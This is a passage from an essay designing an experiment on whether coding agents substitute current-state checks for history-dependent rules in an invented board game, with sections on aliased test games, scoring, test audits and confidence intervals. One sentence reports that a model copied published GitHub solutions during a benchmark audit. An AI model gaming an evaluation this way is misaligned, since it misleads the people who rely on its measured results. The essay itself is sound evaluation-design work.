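The players can see the lamp, so it is part of the position and the rule depends only on the present. But the correct program is the same as in the history version, apart from the variable's name. If agents fail equally often in both versions, the extra code is probably the problem. If they do well with the lamp and badly without it, they can write the code that updates the variable but don't recognize that the program needs a record. The lamp version is longer and tells agents what to store, so it should supplement the matched pair, not replace it.

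The experiment needs more than one pair of rules, since a single pair's wording or proxy may be unusual. Some pairs should have proxies that are too strict. For example, a scout might be allowed to step diagonally only if it has ever visited row 3. A program that checks whether the scout is in row 3 now would wrongly refuse the step after the scout leaves that row. When matching longer sets of rules, the experimenter should consider both the number of rules and how deeply they build on one another. In Świechowski and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell most clearly with depth (a correlation of −0.53), while the accuracy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash fell most clearly with the number of rules (−0.60).

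The experiment also needs many programs if errors are rare. Suppose agents get 3% of history-dependent rules wrong and 1% of the matched rules. The experiment would then need about 770 programs of each kind for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference, and more if programs for the same rule tend to fail together.

### What to vary

The matched pair measures whether history makes a difference. To find out why, the experimenter can vary the conditions under which agents write the code.

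| What to vary | Versions | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How often the proxy agrees with the history | Wardens step only forward; forward or sideways; in any direction | Learned association |
| What the function receives | The position; a state the agent designs; the full list of moves | Interface |
| Familiarity | Chess; chess with new names; an invented game | Recall |
| Wording | "has never moved before"; "is unmoved" | Loose wording |
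| Sample play | None; records of ordinary games | Whether agents fit the rule to examples |
| Testing | One attempt; the agent can run tests and revise | Whether the error appears in the first draft or later |

Changing how wardens step changes how often the starting-square check fails but leaves the vaulting rule the same. If a warden can step only forward, it can never return to its starting square, so the check is always correct. If it can also step sideways, it can leave and return along its own row, and the check then gives the wrong answer. An agent that reasons from the rules should stop using the check once sideways steps are allowed, however rare such returns are. If agents keep using it when returns are rare but not when they are common, they are probably relying on what usually happens in play.

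If the function receives only the position and has no memory, no agent can implement the history version. The experimenter should then record whether the agent points out the problem instead of counting its program as a substitution error. The second interface could follow *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, which leaves the contents of the state to the model. Small details of the interface also matter. In *Boardwalk*, none of the four functions that a programmer must write changes the game's state, so recording a move would mean rewriting an optional fifth function.

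The version with sample play could follow the setup of Lehrach and colleagues, but it should leave out any game in which a warden returns to its starting square, so that the records fit both the rule and the proxy. The experimenter should also save every draft to see whether any agent replaces a correct flag with a starting-square check during revision.

An earlier study, *Building to the Test* (2026), varied how much access two coding agents had to tests while they rebuilt a web component, and graded the results with 222 hidden tests.

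An agent that can write its own tests may still judge them wrongly. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four agents wrote checks from written specifications, and none produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. Most of the violations they missed went undetected even when the researchers substituted scenarios certain to expose them. The vaulting experiment could therefore include a version in which agents receive the moves of Game 2 but not the correct verdict. If this removes the error, agents had failed to think of the case. Otherwise, they probably misjudge it even when they see it.

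Trying every combination in the table would take 216 versions of each rule. Choosing one standard setup and changing one factor at a time takes only ten. It is also worth varying sample play together with how often the proxy fails, because sample play matters most when failures are rare. The same applies to wording and familiarity, because clearer wording can also make a known game easier to recognize.

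### Reverse controls

Agents might confuse any two conditions that usually go together, whichever of them concerns the past. A reverse control tests this by making the old proxy the rule:

> A warden may vault only if it occupies its starting square.

Now South's warden may vault after both Game 1 and Game 2. The tempting mistake is to store whether the warden has moved, which would wrongly forbid the vault after Game 2. If agents make this mistake as often as the original one, they don't favour checking the current state over storing history.

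However, agents could pass this control simply because looking up one square takes less code than adding a flag. To make the choice fairer, the experimenter can supply a `warden_moved` field and the code that updates it in both the history version and the reverse control, so that either condition takes one line. A second rule can give the field an ordinary purpose. For example, a player who cannot move could draw instead of losing if their warden has never moved. This setup shows which condition agents choose when both are easy to check, but not whether they would think to create the field.

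### Do independent readers agree on the rule?

If careful readers disagree about what a rule means, a program that follows one reading isn't clearly wrong. Boardwalk acknowledged after its tests that its rule descriptions may have been unclear on the points that most programs got wrong, such as forced captures in checkers.

In the proposed experiment, at least five people would read each set of rules and say whether South may vault after each of about ten short games, including Games 1 and 2. They would answer before seeing any code or tests, and the experimenter would keep a rule only if all their answers matched.

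Readers should judge whether a specification is clear before they see the hidden tests, because a reader who knows the intended answer can easily find an unclear text clear. For their series of programming requests, Cuadron and Gupta accepted a specification only if three models from different families all judged it specific enough, but those models had already seen the tests. The readers should also be people, because models may share a misreading with the agents in the experiment.

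*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) distinguishes a *gap*, where a text gives no rule, from a *fork*, where it allows incompatible readings. Either matters only if the case can arise and the readings lead to different results. For example, the vaulting rules don't say whether a warden has "moved" if the opponent pushes it, but this gap is harmless because nothing in the game allows pushing.

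The loose wording, "is unmoved", could mean that the warden has never moved or that it is on its starting square. These readings give different verdicts after Game 2, so a starting-square check is not necessarily an error in that version. It is useful to compare the share of programs that adopt each reading with the share of readers who do.

### Do the hidden tests check only what the text states?

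An October 2026 audit shows how often hidden tests can be unfair. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that uses hidden tests to grade agents' changes to real software projects. They call a task valid if its tests pass every solution that satisfies the instructions and fail every other solution. They repaired or removed 480 tasks (66%). The table counts each task under its main defect and gives a comparable mistake in the vaulting experiment for each defect.

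| Main defect | Tasks | A comparable mistake in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or environment | 247 | The test program crashes on correct code |
| Tests check something the text never states | 141 | The tests look for a field called `has_moved` |
| Insufficient tests | 34 | No test game has a warden return to its starting square |
| The text gives away the solution or tests | 22 | The instructions tell the agent to store a flag |
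| The text contradicts the tests | 15 | The tests allow a vault after Game 2 |
| Other | 21 | |

So unstated requirements were the main defect in 19% of all tasks, not 66%. In one example, two agents reported an app's name as "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the test accepted only "Sample".

Other audits report higher figures. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two models judge whether every correct solution a competent developer might write from the specification alone would pass. The models judged that some correct solutions would fail for 35% of the same 731 tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but that figure includes other defects.

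Aggarwal and Hu also loosened the suspect tests in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and 61% of 2,186 previously failing solutions then passed. The 61% figure probably overstates how many were correct. When they loosened tests that seemed fair in the same way, 29% of failing solutions passed, so looser tests may let some wrong solutions through.

The principle in *Relic* (2026) that researchers may hide individual test cases, but not requirements, is a good guide for the vaulting experiment. Agents needn't see Game 2 in advance, as long as the text includes the rule that a warden that has moved may not vault. The tests should play moves from the start of the game and compare the program's list of legal moves with the correct one, ignoring their order. They shouldn't construct a state or inspect its fields, because the agent decides what those fields are.

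The experimenter can check the tests by running them on programs already known to be correct or incorrect. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) calls a solution a *witness* if it follows the task text but differs from the reference solution in a detail that the tests may wrongly require. Its audit flagged the tests for 1,091 of 2,265 training tasks as ones that could reject valid solutions. For vaulting, the tests should accept a witness that stores a flag and one that stores the complete list of moves. They should reject a program that uses a starting-square check and one that omits the condition.

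Whenever Dan and colleagues changed a task's instructions, they had an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution write a program from the new text. They kept the change only if that program passed the hidden tests.

Making the text complete can also reveal too much. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) distinguishes between details that save agents from guessing names and details that reveal how to write the solution. In the main experiment, listing `warden_moved` in the description of the state would be a spoiler, because the agent could infer from it that the program needs a record. The description should list that field only in the version that supplies it on purpose.

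### Recall and easy tasks

Agents may still recall chess after it is renamed. To test this, the experimenter can rename the earlier chess variant in which a king may castle even after moving and returning to its square. If the agents' programs wrongly forbid that move much more often than they forbid the vault in the reverse control, the agents are probably recalling ordinary chess.

Even an invented game can resemble a known one. If the warden's special move were a two-square step forward, agents might apply the rule for a pawn's first move in chess, where checking the starting rank is correct. The vault to row 3 avoids that resemblance, but the condition "has never moved" may still lead agents to draw on the rules for castling. The main comparison should therefore include several unfamiliar games with different special moves.

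Agents should also work without internet access. During the SWE-Bench Pro audit, one model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of those after the researchers blocked the site. An agent building renamed chess could similarly find a chess library, and one building the vaulting game could copy a solution once somebody published it.

The game may also be too easy. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in the repaired benchmark, and a strong agent will probably notice the only unusual condition in a one-paragraph game. The experimenter could put the matched sentences at the same point in a much longer rulebook and include some weaker agents. If every agent still gets both versions right, that would suggest the error is rare under these conditions, though agents might still make it when the rule about the past is harder to spot.

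## How should the results be scored?

Counting failed programs doesn't show whether agents replaced the history-dependent rule or made some other mistake. Aliased pairs, meaning two histories that end in the same position but require different verdicts, are more informative. In the vaulting game, South's warden may vault after Game 1, in which it never moved, but not after Game 2, in which it left its starting square and returned. A program can answer in four ways:

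| Vault after Game 1 | Vault after Game 2 | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Forbidden | The program is right about this pair |
| Allowed | Allowed | Memory is missing, and the condition is too lenient |
| Forbidden | Forbidden | Memory is missing, and the condition is too strict |
| Forbidden | Allowed | The program uses the history wrongly, for example by reading a flag backwards |

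A program that reads only the position must give the same answer to both cases in an aliased pair. It therefore gets half the answers right on any set of these pairs, which could look like partial success. *Contrast sets*, groups of nearly identical questions that can have different answers, can be scored more strictly. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) explains that a model gets credit for a group only if it answers every question in it correctly. If each aliased pair is scored as a group, a position-only program gets zero.

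A program can also treat two histories differently when it shouldn't. Vafa and colleagues score both errors in models that predict sequences. For the vaulting game, the experimenter could compare Game 1 with its mirror image, in which the scouts on the e-file move out and back instead. The vault is legal after both, so different answers would show that the program relies on an irrelevant past event.

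### Identifying the shortcut

After Games 1 and 2, all the pieces are back on their starting squares. A program that checks the warden's square allows the vault both times, but so does one that checks only the warden's row or has no condition. The experimenter needs further tests on which these programs would give different results.

Psychologists have long used this method to study how children reason. In a task described in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, children predict which way a balance will tip. A child who considers only the weights will expect equal weights to balance even when one is farther from the centre. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) applies the idea to language models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. For example, a model that relies only on shared words would wrongly label "The doctor paid the actor" as following from "The doctor was paid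 by the actor".

Four more games would separate several plausible shortcuts in the vaulting game:

- **Game 3:** South a1–a2, North a5–a4, South a2–a1, North a4–a5, South a1–a2, North a5–a4.
- **Game 4:** South c1–c2, North a5–a4, South c2–c1, North a4–a5, South a1–a2, North a5–a4.
- **Game 5:** South c1–b1, North a5–a4.
- **Game 6:** South c1–c2, North a5–a4.

Games 3 and 4 form a second aliased pair, this time with a scout away from its starting square. The table shows whether each program would let South's warden vault to e3. The tests use e3 because a warden on c2 can reach c3 with an ordinary step.

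| What the program requires | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 | Game 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warden has never moved (correct) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| The warden is on its starting square | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The warden is in its starting row | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| All South's pieces are on their starting squares | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
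| The warden did not move on South's last turn | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No South piece has ever moved | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each program gives a different set of answers. The program that checks only South's last turn gets Games 1 and 2 right, so a single pair would have missed its error. Games 5 and 6 are needed because no number of aliased pairs can distinguish a program that checks whether the warden is on its starting square from one that omits the condition entirely. In every aliased pair for this rule, the warden has never moved in one of the games, so it is on c1 in both.

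Some programs will match none of these patterns, and the experimenter should count them as unclassified instead of assigning them to the nearest shortcut. *Inquiry-Based Learning and Conceptual Change in Balance Beam Understanding* sorted children by their answers to balance problems, and 14% of the answer patterns before teaching fell into a group that matched none of the proposed strategies.

### Why someone must also read the code

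Two rows of the table show that identical answers don't prove that a program lacks memory. A program that forbids the vault once any South piece has moved stores a fact about the past, but the wrong one. A program that always allows the vault may have no condition, or it may have a flag that it never sets.

XiangqiBench's check record was always "No", so the software in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* behaved as if it had no memory of checks.

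In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) inspected faulty programs by hand because, they note, different faults can produce identical results, and similar faults can produce different results depending on the input.

A reader of the vaulting code needs to check whether the program stores anything about the warden's earlier moves and whether the vaulting condition uses it. Variable names are not enough to tell, because a program could have a variable called `warden_moved` and recalculate it every turn by checking whether the warden is away from c1. That is a starting-square check, so the reader should count it as a substitution error.

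### Generating the pairs

The experimenter can write the first few pairs by hand, but covering 40 rules with several tests each requires an automatic method. This method needs a trusted reference program, a way to search for pairs, and a way to compare each agent's program with the reference.

The safest reference program keeps the full list of moves and searches it for every verdict. This is slow, but a reader can easily check the program against the written rule. The reference can still be wrong, or follow only one of several reasonable readings of the rule. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 agent-written programs for a missile-defence specification against a reference that had itself passed 82 tests. Some of the disagreements came from an ambiguity in how the specification compared angles. The reference in the vaulting experiment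 should therefore match the human readers' verdicts before it is used for scoring.

The search starts from the opening position and extends every history by every legal move, up to a fixed length. It then groups the histories by final position and by the reference program's verdict. Two histories with the same final position but different verdicts are an aliased pair. Pairs whose histories are equally long, like Games 1 and 2, are preferable.

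Researchers who write game-playing programs call this dependence on earlier moves the *graph history interaction problem*, which the University of Alberta's *The Graph History Interaction (GHI) Problem* describes. Kishimoto and Müller (2005) report that keeping every path separate made searches more than 1,000 times larger for Go on a 4×4 board.

The search for vaulting pairs can avoid most of this work by keeping one history of each length for every combination of position and "has moved" flags, because any other history with the same combination would lead to the same verdicts from then on. The vaulting game is also small, with 12 possible first moves for South and fewer than 25,000 sequences of four moves, counting each player's move separately. Those sequences include Games 1 and 2. Searching up to six moves also finds Games 3 and 4.

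The experimenter plays each game through the reference program and the agent's program and compares their lists of legal moves. This is a form of *differential testing*, which runs several programs for the same task on the same input. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) points out that when the outputs differ, at least one program must be wrong. If the reference is correct, the agent's program is the one with the error.

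Invalid inputs can produce false alarms. *DIFUZZI* (2026), a tool that compares programs in this way, first runs its input generator on 100 random byte sequences and checks that every input is valid. For vaulting, every test must be a legal game from the opening position. The comparison should also ignore moves listed after a game has ended. When Aguilar Martín compared a generated tic-tac-toe program with the true game, the program listed moves in 880 finished positions. This had no effect on play, because a planner never uses the list of moves once a game is over.

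The same search can find tests that separate two shortcuts. The experimenter writes each shortcut as a small program and looks for the shortest game on which the two programs give different results. *BACE* (2026) describes a similar step, in which a language model writes a generator of inputs meant to separate candidate programs that have behaved identically so far.

### Three measures

The *excess error rate* measures how much more often agents fail when a rule depends on the past. It is the share of programs that fail on history-dependent rules minus the share that fail on the matched controls, which are equally hard rules that depend only on the current state.

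The *substitution rate* measures how often agents replace a history-dependent rule with a named proxy. It is the share of all programs for history-dependent rules that follow such a proxy on every test designed to distinguish it from the correct rule and from other shortcuts.

*Harm in use* is the share of real uses in which a wrong verdict changes the outcome. In a game, the outcome could be who wins. For the first-time buyers' tax relief, it would be how many applicants receive relief they aren't entitled to.

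Harm can be small even when errors are common. For example, the fault in XiangqiBench's check record changed whether the model won in only about 0.2% of games. Aguilar Martín proves an upper limit on this harm for planning programs. If a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, a fault can't lower the average score per game by more than the probability that the planner's search ever uses the faulty part of the program.

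If the same game is played twice with the same random choices, once with the correct program and once with the faulty one, the two games are identical until the planner queries a case on which the programs differ. Only games that reach such a case can end differently, and each can lose at most one point, so the average loss is at most the fraction of games that reach one. The actual loss may be much lower. In Aguilar Martín's game Beacon, every game reaches the faulty part, but the loss is half a point because two correct programs would have drawn.

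Programs that can't play the game at all should be handled separately. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests, so that failed attempts wouldn't distort their comparison. In the vaulting experiment, the basic tests should cover only the text that both versions share. The experimenter should still report how many programs fail these tests in each version, because a history-dependent rule might make more programs fail completely.

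### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter has 40 pairs of rules, each consisting of a history-dependent rule and its matched control. An agent writes five programs for every rule, which gives 200 programs of each kind. The following results are invented:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on history-dependent rules | 36 of 200 | 18% |
| Failures on controls | 14 of 200 | 7% |
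| Excess error rate | 18% − 7% | 11 percentage points |
| Substitution rate | 27 of 200 | 13.5% |

Of the 36 failed programs, 27 follow the named proxy on every discriminating test. The other nine either follow another shortcut or match no known pattern. The substitution rate can be higher than the excess error rate because only the excess error rate subtracts failures on controls.

The experimenter should also count how many programs for the controls follow the controls' own proxies. Even if all 14 failures did, the rate would be 7%, about half the rate for history-dependent rules.

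Suppose the wrong verdict changes the winner in 2% of games played with those 27 programs. The rate of harm in use is then 2% for someone who has one of them, but about 0.27% for someone who picks one of the 200 programs at random.

### Why the rules, not the programs, are the sample

Five programs for the same rule share its wording, its difficulty and its most tempting shortcut, so they may all fail together. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval treats the 200 programs of each kind as independent. It would give an interval for the excess of about 5 to 17 percentage points, which seems to rule out zero but may be too narrow.

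There is good evidence that generated programs tend to fail the same tests. Nogueira and colleagues compared programs from 12 models on 224 problems. On average, about 66% of pairs of programs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The overlap was greater when both programs came from the same model.

Ron and colleagues found 429 inputs on which at least two of their 48 programs failed, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115. One requirement was to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles are the same for some triangles but not for others. Programs from different agents and in different programming languages made this same mistake.

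To allow for shared failures, the experimenter should first calculate one difference for each pair of rules. If *d* is the failure rate on the history-dependent rule minus the failure rate on its control, the excess *D* is the average of the 40 values of *d*. Its standard error, which measures the uncertainty from having only *n* = 40 pairs, is

SE = √[ Σ(*d* − *D*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) ]

The same totals can then lead to very different conclusions:

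| How the 36 and 14 failures fall | Excess | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out: 22 pairs have one more failure on the history-dependent rule, and 18 have equal numbers | 11 points | 8 to 14 points |
| Concentrated: all five programs fail on seven history-dependent rules and two controls, with one and four failures on two other rules | 11 points | −4 to 26 points |

In the concentrated case, the result depends on only 11 of the 40 pairs. Another set of 40 rules might include fewer of the difficult history-dependent ones, so the experiment can't rule out that the true excess is zero.

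*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes an ordinary reading test for language models, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the many questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error.

Writing more programs for each rule reduces the standard error only up to a limit. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Taking five answers per question instead of one reduces the variance, the square of the standard error, by 53%, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Using five times as many questions would reduce it by 80%. If all the programs for a rule succeed or fail together, the experiment could therefore need about 770 rules of each kind, rather than the 770 programs of each kind estimated in the previous section.

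Forty is also a small sample for the formula above. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that such intervals can be unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. A simple alternative is to swap the labels "history" and "control" at random within each pair and calculate how often the difference would be at least as large as the real one, in either direction. The probability is about one in two million for the spread-out results and about 14% for the concentrated results, so chance remains a plausible explanation for the concentrated results.

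If the experiment includes several agents, a statistical model can estimate the effects of rules and agents together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes one that gives every group of related questions its own adjustment. The model assumes that results are equally correlated within every group, which may be wrong here, since one rule could cause errors in all five programs while another causes only occasional errors.

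The software library *evalci* (2026) instead repeatedly draws whole groups at random and measures how much the result varies. XiangqiBench did the same with its 119 starting positions, keeping all the models and trials for a position together. If several of the 40 rules are variations on one idea, such as "has never moved" in different games, the experimenter should draw them as a single group too.

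### What would count against the hypothesis

Before the experiment, the experimenter should set the largest excess that would count as negligible. If that limit is 3 points, an interval from −1 to 2 points would be evidence against the hypothesis. The interval from −4 to 26 points would not be evidence for or against it, even though it includes zero.

A clear excess would not settle the question either, because other results could still point to a different explanation:

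| Result | More likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Most failures follow no named proxy | History-dependent rules are harder, but agents don't replace them with checks on the current state |
| Agents follow proxies just as often on the controls | Agents take shortcuts with rules of every kind |
| Agents fail just as often when a visible lamp records the warden's first move | Agents have trouble updating a stored value |
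| Agents wrongly use history just as often in the reverse control | Agents confuse conditions that usually go together |
| Only one agent or a few related rules produce the excess | The error is specific to that agent or those rules |

The experimenter should also list the proxies before seeing any agent's code. With only six yes-or-no tests, someone who looks long enough can probably find a condition that matches almost any faulty program. If the code suggests a new proxy, the experimenter can add it to the list but should count it only in programs for rules that weren't used to find it.
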